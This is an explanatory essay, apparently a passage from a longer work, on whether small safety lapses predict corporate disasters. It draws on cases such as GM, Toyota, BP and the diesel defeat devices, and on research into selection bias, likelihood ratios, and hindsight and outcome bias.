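Two car makers completed deferred prosecution agreements after safety offences. In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion for misleading the public about cars that could accelerate unexpectedly. Floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal in some models, and in others the pedal itself could stick. In September 2015 General Motors (GM) agreed to pay $900 million for concealing a faulty ignition switch, which could cut the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. GM's own compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths. Both companies accepted monitors for three years. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against Toyota in 2017 and against GM in 2018.

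Neither company has had another safety scandal in the United States on the scale of the first, but their later records are not clean. In January 2021, Toyota agreed to pay $180 million for filing late reports on emission defects for about a decade. The delays lasted until at least late 2015, overlapping with the first part of its safety agreement. In 2024, Toyota also acknowledged improper certification tests in Japan, including some related to crash safety.

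GM's case is closer to a repeat offence. In October 2023 in San Francisco, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, GM's majority-owned subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal road-safety regulator, the same agency that GM had misled about the switch. In November 2024 Cruise accepted its own deferred prosecution agreement and a $500,000 fine.

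A forecaster could count GM as a success because it completed its agreement, or as a repeat offender because its subsidiary Cruise misled the same regulator. Cruise was a start-up that GM bought in 2016, with its own managers and a different technology, so the resemblance between the two cases is weak evidence of a shared cause. Still, with so few cases, how GM is counted makes a large difference to the forecast.

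### What the Justice Department's count can show

Monaco had her staff examine the department's data on corporate settlements, and they found that between 10% and 20% of recent significant criminal settlements with companies involved a company that had settled with the department before. She wondered whether repeated agreements led companies to treat fines as a cost of doing business. She also told prosecutors to consider a company's whole record, including offences unlike the new one, and to start by assuming that all of it might be relevant.

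Monaco's percentage is the share of settlements that involve previous offenders, whereas a forecaster needs the share of previous offenders that offend again. The same percentage is also consistent with previous offenders being more or less risky than other companies, depending on how many of each there are. In an invented example, prosecutors reach 40 significant settlements a year, and six of them, or 15%, are with previous offenders. If there are 400 previous offenders, 1.5% of them settle again each year. If there are also 4,000 comparable companies with no earlier settlement, the other 34 settlements amount to 0.85% of those companies, so previous offenders are nearly twice as likely to settle. If there are only 1,000 such companies, their rate is 3.4%, and previous offenders are less than half as likely to settle.

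The repeat offenders that Lund and Sarin studied were unusually large, which makes them hard to compare with other companies. Monaco described a company investigated over antitrust, then tax, then sanctions, all within a few years. Such a record might mean that the company is bad, or only that it has many departments. The count also combines safety offences with bribery, tax and other crimes, and a second tax offence is weak evidence about the risk of an explosion.

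A count of declared breaches would test promises more directly, but it would depend heavily on when prosecutors choose to declare one. Monaco mentioned only two recent breach notices, without naming the companies or giving a total. Prosecutors may overlook a minor breach because reopening a case is slow and expensive, or because they don't want to admit that their agreement failed. A low count could mean that companies keep their promises or that prosecutors rarely enforce them.

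Closer supervision also uncovers more breaches. Carnival's auditors could find plastic in food waste that might have gone unnoticed on another company's ship. Boeing told prosecutors about the false stamps in South Carolina while they were reviewing its compliance. An aircraft maker with no such agreement might have corrected the records without telling prosecutors.

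## Choosing cases by how they ended

Boeing, BP, PG&E, Purdue Pharma, Volkswagen and Facebook are well-known cases because they failed. People who argue that small lapses foreshadow large failures pick these companies because they also had earlier lapses. A company with similar lapses and no disaster rarely attracts an inquiry, so its history is much harder to find.

Social scientists call studying only cases that ended in a particular way "selecting on the outcome". This method can't show whether companies with small safety lapses have costly safety failures more often than comparable companies without them.

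Political scientists have often made the same mistake. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) looks at research on why Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had grown so quickly. All five governments kept tight control over workers, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped an economy grow. Geddes scored a much larger group of developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones.

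A researcher can also select on the outcome by accident. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year and African ones by 1.0%, so a specialist who studied only East Asia was mostly studying fast growers. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression seemed to account for 56% of the variation in growth, compared with 7% in the larger group. In that larger group, more repression went with slightly slower growth. Someone who finds companies through accident reports or lists of record fines has the same problem.

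The five successes were not good evidence for the theory. Geddes did not claim to have disproved it, however, since a fuller analysis might take other influences on growth into account.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 20 go on to have a costly failure. Eighteen of those 20 had an earlier lapse on record, but so did 588 of the 980 that did not fail.

| | Failed | Did not fail | Total | Chance of failure |
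|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse on record | 18 | 588 | 606 | 3.0% |
| Clean record | 2 | 392 | 394 | 0.5% |
| All companies | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

In this example, 90% of the companies that had a safety failure had earlier lapses, but so did 60% of the other companies. A lapse therefore raises the chance of failure only from the base rate of 2% to about 3%. Someone who studied only the failures would see just the 90% and could mistake a lapse for a strong warning sign. A clean record is more informative, because it cuts the chance of failure to about 0.5%.

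The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should change a forecast. For a lapse, it is the share of failing companies that had one divided by the share of other companies that had one, or 90% ÷ 60% = 1.5. For a clean record it is 10% ÷ 40% = 0.25. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless, because it is equally common in both groups. The ratio applies to odds, so a forecaster uses it like this:

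1. Turn the base rate into odds. Twenty failures to 980 non-failures is 1 to 49, or about 0.0204.
2. Multiply by the likelihood ratio. For a lapse, 0.0204 × 1.5 = 0.0306.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability. 0.0306 ÷ 1.0306 is about 3%.

For a clean record, the same steps give 0.0204 × 0.25 = 0.0051, or about 0.5%.

Research on the 20 failures alone can show only that 90% of them had lapses, not how common lapses were among the other 980 companies. If 882 of those companies had lapses, the ratio would be 1 and a lapse would not help predict failure. If only 49 did, the ratio would be 18, and a company with a lapse would have a 27% chance of failing. Boeing and the other five companies can't be used to estimate even the share of failures preceded by lapses, because people choose them partly for their lapses.

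#### Rarer and graver lapses

Now suppose a forecaster counts only grave lapses, such as ignoring a hazard that a regulator has pointed out. Eight of the 20 failing companies had one, as did 49 of the other 980. The likelihood ratio is 40% ÷ 5% = 8, and 8 of the 57 companies with a grave lapse fail, or 14%. That is seven times the base rate and probably enough to justify an inspection, though most of these companies don't fail.

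The stricter definition also misses 12 of the 20 failures, so the absence of a grave lapse is only mildly reassuring. It lowers the chance of failure from 2% to 1.3%.

Multiplying by the ratio again for each further lapse works only if each lapse adds independent evidence. Two ordinary lapses would then count for 2.25 and three for about 3.4. Five late filings from one understaffed office are not independent, so they should count as closer to one lapse than to five.

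#### Lapses that nobody finds

The example also assumes that every lapse is discovered. Suppose inspectors find only half of the ordinary lapses, whether or not the company later fails. A company with a recorded lapse still has a 3% chance of failure, but a clean record is now much weaker evidence of safety. Many companies with clean records have undiscovered lapses, which raises the chance of failure for a company with a clean record from 0.5% to 1.6%.

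Unequal scrutiny creates a different error. If investigators find every lapse at the companies that failed but only half of the lapses at other companies, the figures become 90% and 30%, and the likelihood ratio appears to be 3 instead of 1.5. Counting only lapses recorded before the failure reduces this problem.

### Defeat devices

Defeat devices, which cut back a vehicle's pollution controls in ordinary driving, allow a real comparison because US regulators have caught many manufacturers using them. Volkswagen was not unusual even in 1973, when the EPA also told Chrysler, Ford, GM and Toyota to stop using switches that turned off pollution controls in cold weather. The four companies agreed but denied that the switches were defeat devices.

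In 1995 GM agreed to a $45 million settlement over about 470,000 Cadillacs. Gardner Web explains that a computer chip kept the engine from stalling when the air conditioning was on, but also increased carbon monoxide emissions. GM called the dispute "a matter of interpretation", according to the Daily Herald. In 1998 Ford settled for $7.8 million over software in 60,000 vans that saved fuel at highway speeds but increased nitrogen oxide emissions. Honda settled that year for $267 million after disabling a device for detecting engine misfires in 1.6 million cars. Biesecker reports that drivers who saw no warning light kept driving cars that needed repair.

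The biggest case of the decade involved seven makers of truck engines. According to the Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), they had sold 1.3 million engines that passed the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the highway. The companies denied the accusation and said the EPA had known about their designs, Transport Topics reported in *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*.

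Together the seven had 95% of the American market for heavy-duty diesel engines. A lapse that common can't distinguish one company from another. If 95% of the companies that never fail have a certain lapse, its likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, even if every failing company has it. Market share is not the same as the share of companies, but the market clearly had few competitors without the lapse to use for comparison.

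#### Which of them offended again?

Five of the seven truck-engine makers later had another emissions case:

- **Cummins** is the only one known to have had a second defeat-device case. In January 2024 it agreed to a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act, according to the Justice Department's announcement of the settlement. The case covered about 630,000 Ram pickup trucks. The EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the settlement says that Cummins used one illegal program in models from 2013 to 2018 and a different one in 2019.
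- **Volvo** broke the 1998 settlement itself. In 2012 a court awarded a $72 million penalty in a dispute about the company's promise to meet some later standards early, and an appeal court upheld it in 2014, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Volvo Powertrain Corp. Settlement*.
- **Caterpillar** agreed to pay $2.55 million over more than 590,000 engines that it had allegedly shipped without the correct emission controls, according to the EPA's *Caterpillar Inc. Clean Air Act Settlement* (2011). The company told Truckinginfo that the vast majority of the engines it had shipped separately received the right controls when they were installed, and that it was recalling only 925.
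- **Detroit Diesel** allegedly sold 7,786 engines for model year 2010 without a valid certificate. It agreed to pay a $14 million penalty and spend $14.5 million on cutting pollution, the Justice Department announced.
- **Navistar** sold 7,749 engines as certified 2009 models, although it had finished making them in 2010, after stricter limits took effect. It agreed to pay $52 million, according to the Justice Department.

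The other two, Mack and Renault's truck business, became part of Volvo in 2001. The repeat rate is therefore one in seven for defeat devices and five in seven for emissions offences of any kind. Neither rate is a likelihood ratio, which would also require the later records of similar engine makers that had not used defeat devices in the 1990s.

The count also depends on when the study period ends. Geddes describes how the economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after two years of unusually low figures, and suggested that countries eventually learn to control the problem, but Chile later had hyperinflation. Someone who reviewed the truck-engine makers in 2012 would have found no second defeat device at Cummins and might have concluded that the company had learned its lesson. The EPA discovered the second device's software through special tests it introduced after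 the Volkswagen scandal of 2015.

Among the car makers, Volkswagen later committed an enormous diesel fraud, while nothing comparable appears to have come to light at GM, Ford or Honda. GM concealed its deadly ignition switch, but that was a different hazard. Ford's later record is still in dispute. In July 2026 it and four other manufacturers largely won the first stage of a diesel emissions case in the High Court in London, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The trial examined 20 sample vehicles, and the judge rejected most of the main accusations but found some fault, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. The owners' lawyers want to appeal, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026).

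Other companies may have cheated without anyone noticing. Biesecker quotes Donald Stedman, a chemist who specialised in measuring on-road emissions, as saying that every car company had an incentive to cheat and "some of them get caught". If he was right, many of the companies counted as clean in this comparison also cheated.

Using a defeat device in the 1970s or 1990s was therefore weak evidence that a manufacturer would later commit a fraud like Volkswagen's. It was better evidence that the manufacturer would have further trouble over emissions, although most of the industry seems to have had such trouble.

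### Refineries

BP stands out much more clearly from its competitors. In June 2007, two years after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began inspecting refineries across the country. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the results up to February 2010. OSHA calls a violation wilful if the employer intentionally disregarded safety or was plainly indifferent to it.

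| Company | Wilful violations | Other violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 829 | 33 | 862 |
| Sunoco | 8 | 119 | 127 |
| ConocoPhillips | 4 | 115 | 119 |
| Citgo | 2 | 99 | 101 |

BP had 97% of the industry's 851 wilful violations, all at its refineries in Texas City and Toledo, Ohio. OSHA classed 760 of these as "egregious", its gravest category. The other 53 refineries that OSHA inspected had only one egregious violation between them, according to StrategicRISK's *Safety inspectors cite two BP refineries 760 times for safety violations*.

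The less serious violations give a completely different ranking, with BP having far fewer than each of the other three companies. The totals don't account for the different number of refineries each company had, and inspectors may have classed as wilful at BP what they would have called serious elsewhere. Still, less serious violations were common across the industry, and a forecaster who ignored the wilful category would have had no reason to pick out BP.

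OSHA officials told the Center for Public Integrity that they had treated BP so severely because it had failed to correct the types of problems that led to the Texas City explosion, even after OSHA pointed them out. At Toledo, BP had fixed problems in one part of the refinery but not in another. Truthout quotes Jordan Barab, then acting head of OSHA, as saying that a settlement had given BP four years to correct hazards at Texas City, and that inspectors had found hundreds of violations of that settlement and hundreds of new violations.

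#### How large was the difference?

The 97% figure probably exaggerates how much worse BP was. OSHA can penalise each instance of an egregious violation separately instead of issuing one citation for the broken rule. According to ISHN's *OSHA hammers BP again* (2010), OSHA did this for 39 of the 42 wilful violations it alleged at Toledo. If all 39 had involved one rule and OSHA had grouped them, Toledo would have had four wilful violations, fewer than Sunoco had in total.

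BP also received more attention from inspectors. OSHA spent six months at Texas City checking whether the company had complied with its settlement. By contrast, Bill Hoyle, who had led the Chemical Safety Board's investigation of the explosion, told the Center for Public Integrity that the national programme covered only one or two units at each refinery. BP was contesting the proposed fines of $87 million for Texas City and $3 million for Toledo, so the violations behind them were still allegations.

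Even so, different methods of counting probably don't explain the whole gap. Inspectors could have used the egregious category at any of the other refineries but did so only once. BP's failure to correct known hazards after a fatal explosion also seems a good reason to use it.

#### What the violations predicted

OSHA made its findings after the Texas City explosion, so they could not have been used to predict it. They preceded the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, but that happened at an offshore well, with different equipment and a different regulator. The next fatal refinery accident is a fairer test of how well the findings predicted such accidents.

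On 2 April 2010 a fire killed seven workers at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington. In October 2008 the state had cited the refinery for 17 process-safety violations, all classed as serious. After negotiations, it dropped 14 of them and cut the proposed fine from $85,700 to $12,250. Ranking refiners by their wilful violations in March 2010 would have drawn attention to BP rather than Tesoro.

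The ranking could still be useful despite this. In the worked example, grave lapses made failure much more likely, yet counting only those lapses also missed most of the failures. But one fire at Tesoro and one blowout at BP are far too few cases to estimate a likelihood ratio.

### Heinrich's ratio

The idea that small accidents foreshadow large ones has been popular in workplace safety for almost a century. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle and infer that fewer minor accidents will mean fewer major ones.

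That inference holds only if the minor and major accidents have the same causes. In a factory with 300 slips on wet floors and one boiler explosion, drying the floors would prevent most of the accidents but would not make another explosion less likely. Heinrich's later editions restricted the ratio to accidents of the same kind, but many users of the triangle ignored the restriction.

The safety consultant Fred Manuele has argued that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones. He cited American insurance data from 1999 to 2003, when the number of the cheapest injury claims fell by about a third and that of the most expensive by less than a tenth. If both had the same causes, one would expect them to have fallen by more similar amounts. But the cost of a claim is only a rough measure of how severe the injury was.

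Matthew Hallowell and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analysed 17 years of data covering more than three trillion hours of work. They found no discernible link between recordable injury rates and deaths. They also found that changes in the injury rate were almost entirely random, because most companies have too few injuries for a reliable rate. This randomness could hide a weak link between injury rates and deaths, but a company's injury rate would still be a poor guide to its risk of a fatal accident.

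Barab similarly told the Center for Public Integrity that low injury rates at refineries do not reliably predict whether a catastrophe will happen.

A forecaster needs to know whether companies with more minor accidents than their competitors also have more major ones. Even a correct version of Heinrich's ratio would not show this, because it gives only the proportion of accidents that are serious.

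### What case studies can do

Case studies are still useful. Geddes thinks they are ideal for working out how something happened and identifying possible causes, although they cannot test a theory by themselves. At PG&E, for example, an incorrect database entry led engineers to choose an inspection method that could not find a faulty weld. A survey of 1,000 utilities might show that companies with bad records have more explosions, but it would not show that sequence of events or where someone could have interrupted it.

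Case studies also help researchers decide what to count. Before the explosion at the Texas City refinery, injuries there were falling while leaks were rising. A statistician who did not know this might have collected injury rates from every refinery in the country and learned very little about explosions.

A single case can also refute a sweeping claim. The Texas City explosion disproves the claim that postponing repairs to a gauge never does any harm. But one case doesn't show how often such delays end in disaster, so it can't justify the claim that a company with broken gauges will probably have one.

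How much selection matters depends partly on what a researcher wants to explain. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that even researchers who don't care whether their findings generalize should worry about selection bias. They also think misunderstandings about the outcome under study have sometimes hindered the debate. A researcher can learn a lot about why the Texas City tower overflowed by studying that refinery alone, but explaining why refineries explode also requires looking at refineries that did not.

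#### Adding companies that did not fail

Even a small comparison can help. The sociologist Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and thought that foreign military threats helped to cause them. Geddes tested this theory on Latin American countries with the social conditions that Skocpol considered necessary for a revolution. In seven cases a country lost a war and was invaded or lost territory, but had no revolution in the next 20 years. Of the revolutions in Bolivia, Mexico and Nicaragua, only Bolivia's followed such a defeat. Geddes did not consider this a definitive test, partly because she had not chosen the countries at random, but it was enough to cast doubt on the theory.

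Medical researchers study rare diseases more systematically, using case-control studies that compare patients with similar people who don't have the disease. For the 1,000 imaginary companies, a researcher could examine all 20 failures and a random sample of 50 of the others. About 30 of the 50 would have lapses, so the researcher would get roughly the right likelihood ratio, 90% ÷ 60% = 1.5, after studying only 70 companies. The base rate would have to come from another source, because the researcher decided how many failures to include.

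Choosing the comparison group would be harder with real companies. Boeing has only one close competitor, Airbus. There are more refineries and drug companies to compare, and regulators inspect many of them under the same rules.

### Lapses that distinguish companies

Late reports, ordinary safety citations and offences that most companies in an industry commit seem to be poor ways to tell companies apart. The most promising sign is a company's failure to correct a serious hazard after a regulator has pointed it out, particularly if its competitors do correct such hazards. OSHA gave this as its main reason for treating BP differently, and such a failure is also harder to explain as an honest mistake.

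The evidence for this comes mostly from one company in one industry. Boeing's repeated failure to meet its deadlines for fixing misshapen fasteners looks similar but adds little support, because nobody has counted how often manufacturers without a disaster miss such deadlines. The test also works only where regulators inspect companies, tell them what to fix and come back to check, so it would miss a dangerous company that was never inspected.

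## Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Comparing companies by their safety lapses requires deciding which lapses were serious. People who judge Boeing's or BP's lapses today know what accidents followed, and this can mislead them in two ways. Hindsight bias is judging an event to have been more foreseeable than it was because one knows it happened. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

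Suppose 8% of patients die from a certain heart operation, and a surgeon who knows this decides to operate. The patient dies. A reviewer who now believes the surgeon should have expected a much higher risk than 8% is showing hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts the 8% figure but still thinks worse of the decision than if the patient had lived is showing only outcome bias.

### The original experiments and their replications

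In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff gave students a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible endings. One group did not learn which ending had happened. Each of four other groups read a different ending as fact, so three groups read a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description.

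Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. Reading an ending raised its estimated probability in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of British officers learning caution from early defeats at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 among students who did not know the ending.

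In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an ending but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students who knew an ending guessed the answers of students who did not, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. The third task most resembles judging a company, because it involves estimating what other people could have foreseen.

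Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated outcome bias by giving 20 students all the relevant probabilities. The students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). A physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that had an 8% death rate scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched pairs, students rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the result was good. This may understate the bias, because each student saw both versions and many said they had repeated their earlier rating.

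*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the physician had. It also appeared among the 44 participants who said the outcome should not count. Most of the others thought it should, so they were judging by results on principle.

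The evidence for hindsight bias is more mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) analysed 122 studies and called the overall effect small, reporting a correlation of 0.17, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations.

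Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures is Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), which tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all its comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other may come from the same project, since the two summaries are almost identical.

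Hindsight bias can take different forms. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. Hindsight bias is probably real but modest on average, so it should matter most in close cases.

### A flood case before mock jurors

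Negligence suits often involve such close cases. Under a formula that American courts often cite, a defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. That probability has to be an estimate that was reasonable before the accident.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can apply this formula after an accident. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge. Employing someone to watch the bridge through the winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the precaution was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

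| What the students heard | Thought the city should pay for the precaution, or should have |
|---|---|
| A planning hearing before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| A trial after a flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| The same trial, with a warning from the judge about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The witnesses gave nearly the same evidence at the hearing and the trial. About three-quarters of the students at the hearing thought the precaution was not worth its cost, but a majority of those at the trial considered it negligent to go without it. The judge's warning made almost no difference, even though it included an instruction to think of ways events could have turned out differently.

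This was a small study of students who decided alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. More importantly, the gap between the groups does not show which was closer to the truth. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet caused harm. If so, some of the apparent hindsight bias corrects an earlier mistake.

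### How the biases enter investigations

Hindsight is useful for deciding what to do next. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a doctor who sees a tumour on a recent X-ray. The doctor should use that X-ray to treat the patient, but it is not evidence that a colleague should have seen the tumour on an earlier one. The same distinction matters in accident investigations, because investigators try to prevent the next accident and people use their reports to assign blame for the last one.

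Investigators usually work backwards from the accident, so each decision looks like a point where someone chose wrongly. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, objects that the people involved often did not see that they had a choice. Showing that a different action would have prevented the accident does not explain why they acted as they did.

Dekker's main example is an American Airlines flight that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The official investigators partly blamed the crew's haste, but to show it they combined remarks made in different contexts over more than half an hour of flight. Boeing, which made the aircraft, listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning the wrong way. Dekker draws here on work by Woods, Cook and colleagues, who distinguish information that was physically available from information that busy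 people could have noticed.

The same problem affects the search for warnings. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The space shuttle came back with anomalies after every mission, and the damaged O-rings stand out among them partly because we know what happened to Challenger. To judge how clear that warning was, an investigator also has to examine the anomalies that seemed just as worrying but did not lead to an accident.

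Departures from procedure are equally easy to overrate. According to Dekker, people almost never follow written rules exactly, even when nothing goes wrong. A broken rule is therefore weak evidence of an accident's cause unless there is a way it could have led to the accident. Such a link existed at Texas City, where BP's operators filled a tower for three hours without letting any liquid out. Nobody has found one between Boeing's late fuel-tank paperwork and the 737 MAX crashes.

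Henriksen and Kaplan, writing about medicine in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, worry that important lessons go unlearned when investigators merely retrace someone else's decisions. Richard Booth, a British safety specialist, makes a similar complaint about the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. A storage tank overflowed after its gauge stuck and a separate safety switch failed. Prosecutors argued that the oil company Total, which was responsible for safety there, should have foreseen a major explosion. But oil companies and their regulator had believed that the worst an overflow could cause was a fire inside the wall around the tank. Booth thinks the effort to blame Total hid a more useful lesson, that even good audits may not reveal what happens from day to day at a subsidiary.

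Total had hired Booth as an expert, and he warns readers that this may have biased him. His account also contains evidence against the company's operation. The control-room staff knew that the gauge was unreliable, so an overflow was foreseeable even if the explosion was not.

Dekker's remedy is to ask why each action made sense to the people who took it. This works well for pilots and nurses, who rarely mean to cause an accident. It is less useful for Volkswagen's diesel engineers, who knew they were deceiving the regulator. Cheating made sense to them given their deadlines and targets, but a reader can understand that decision and still condemn it.

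### When luck hides a lapse

Before a disaster, outcome bias can work in the opposite direction, making risky decisions look better than they were. In near-miss experiments, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judge a risky decision to be sound when luck prevents the harm. Participants in the medical experiments likewise thought better of the same gamble when it succeeded. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, a study described by Aiyer and colleagues, found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that it was little evidence against the strategy.

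At Texas City, operators had often overfilled the tower during restarts without causing an explosion, which may have made the practice look safe. But a run of good results is weak evidence about a rare disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that each such restart had a 5% chance of ending in an explosion. Ten in a row would still pass safely about 60% of the time, compared with 100% if the practice were perfectly safe. The likelihood ratio is 100% ÷ 60%, or about 1.7, so ten uneventful restarts should make a manager only slightly more confident that the practice is safe.

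People are therefore likely to underrate a lapse while nothing has gone wrong and overrate it after a failure. Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement may be an example, since prosecutors declared a breach only after the Alaska Airlines blowout.

This asymmetry adds to the problem of unequal scrutiny. Even if investigators find every lapse, they may call a lapse grave at a company that failed and a similar one trivial at a company that did not. Grave lapses would then look more predictive than they are, even in a fair sample of companies.

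### Warnings that people wrote down at the time

A company accused of ignoring a warning can always reply that the warning is obvious only in hindsight, but that reply also needs evidence. One reader of Booth's article responded that people who allege hindsight bias should explain how it arose in that particular case.

A bad outcome can also be fair evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey ruled this out in their experiments by telling participants everything the decision-maker knew. In real cases, outsiders rarely know that much. Baron and Hershey think people who know only the outcome can reasonably suspect that an accident resulted from poor decisions, and they mention space-shuttle accidents as an example. Outcomes are especially useful evidence when decision-makers have a motive to mislead the people judging them, as Volkswagen's did. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia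 Law Review, criticises courts for having no consistent approach to such evidence.

The best answer to the charge of hindsight is a document from before the event. A simple test of such a document has four steps:

1. Set aside everything that people wrote or said after the event.
2. Check whether the document identifies the hazard that later did the harm, and not just a general danger.
3. Find out who had the document and whether they could have acted on it in time.
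4. Read it alongside the other warnings and reassurances of the period, to see whether it would have stood out.

Boeing's simulator test of November 2012 counts as a warning even after allowing for hindsight. Almost six years before the first 737 MAX crash, a pilot in the test took more than 10 seconds to counter the MCAS software, and slow pilot response was the right hazard to worry about. One pilot's result is thin evidence, and federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but the result was a good reason to test more pilots. Boeing staff repeated the finding in several internal documents from 2015 onward, so it does not stand out only because later investigators chose it.

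The test has different answers for different people. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result, and the chief project engineer said he had not known of it. The document shows that the company had a warning, but not that every decision-maker ignored it.

Eight days before the Texas City explosion, BP's safety plan for the site listed the risk of a death there within 12 to 18 months. The entry was a poor warning of the explosion, although it looks prophetic in hindsight, because three workers had already died at the site in other accidents in the previous ten months. Even if deaths happened at random and at only a third of that rate, the chance of at least one more in 12 to 18 months would have been between 70% and 83%, so the prediction would probably have come true without an explosion. The plan was a good reason to worry about the refinery, but this entry gave no reason to look at the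 tower. The eight earlier releases of flammable material from the tower's disposal stack were a much better warning.

Someone still has to choose which documents to test, and that person usually knows what happened. A fairer test would mix the company's whole file with files from similar companies that had no disaster, and give them all to readers who do not know the outcomes. These readers would be in much the same position as Fischhoff's students who had read no ending. Even this test would favour companies that write little down or destroy their records. Volkswagen admitted obstructing justice by destroying documents, so a lack of written warnings does not show that nobody gave any.

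### Remedies

Telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the research since Fischhoff's paper. Kamin and Rachlinski list other methods that have failed, including urging people to try harder and rewarding them for unbiased answers. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more optimistic about jury instructions and reports "promising effectiveness" for one of them.

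The best-supported remedy is to make people explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which doctors learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the other doctors, though they still showed some. The judge in Kamin and Rachlinski's study only asked jurors to imagine alternatives, which may be why that instruction failed. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of ten may decide that nothing else could have happened.

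It may also help to ask separately for a hindsight estimate and a foresight estimate. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome first estimated its probability with hindsight, averaging 59%. They then gave a foresight estimate, which averaged 49%. People may be able to set aside their knowledge of the outcome better than the older experiments suggest, if the question makes clear which estimate to give.

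Expertise is less reliable protection. The 1991 meta-analysis found less hindsight bias among people who knew the subject, but Guilbault and colleagues used a stricter definition of expertise and found no relation. Experienced accident investigators therefore can't assume they are immune.

Courts could in theory hide the outcome by holding a separate trial on whether the defendant was careless. But jurors would probably guess that an accident had happened, since otherwise there would be no trial. Aiyer and colleagues cite research on outcome bias in which people relied less on results after researchers drew their attention to the decision-maker's intentions.

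Dekker offers investigators a longer procedure:

1. Set out the events in order, in the language of the people who do the work.
2. Divide them into episodes.
3. Establish what information was available in each episode.
4. Work out what the people involved were trying to do and what they noticed.
5. Only then move to general explanations, such as haste or poor judgement, and tie each one to specific evidence.

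Dekker presents this as a way to make an investigator's reasoning easier to check but does not report an experiment showing that it reduces bias.

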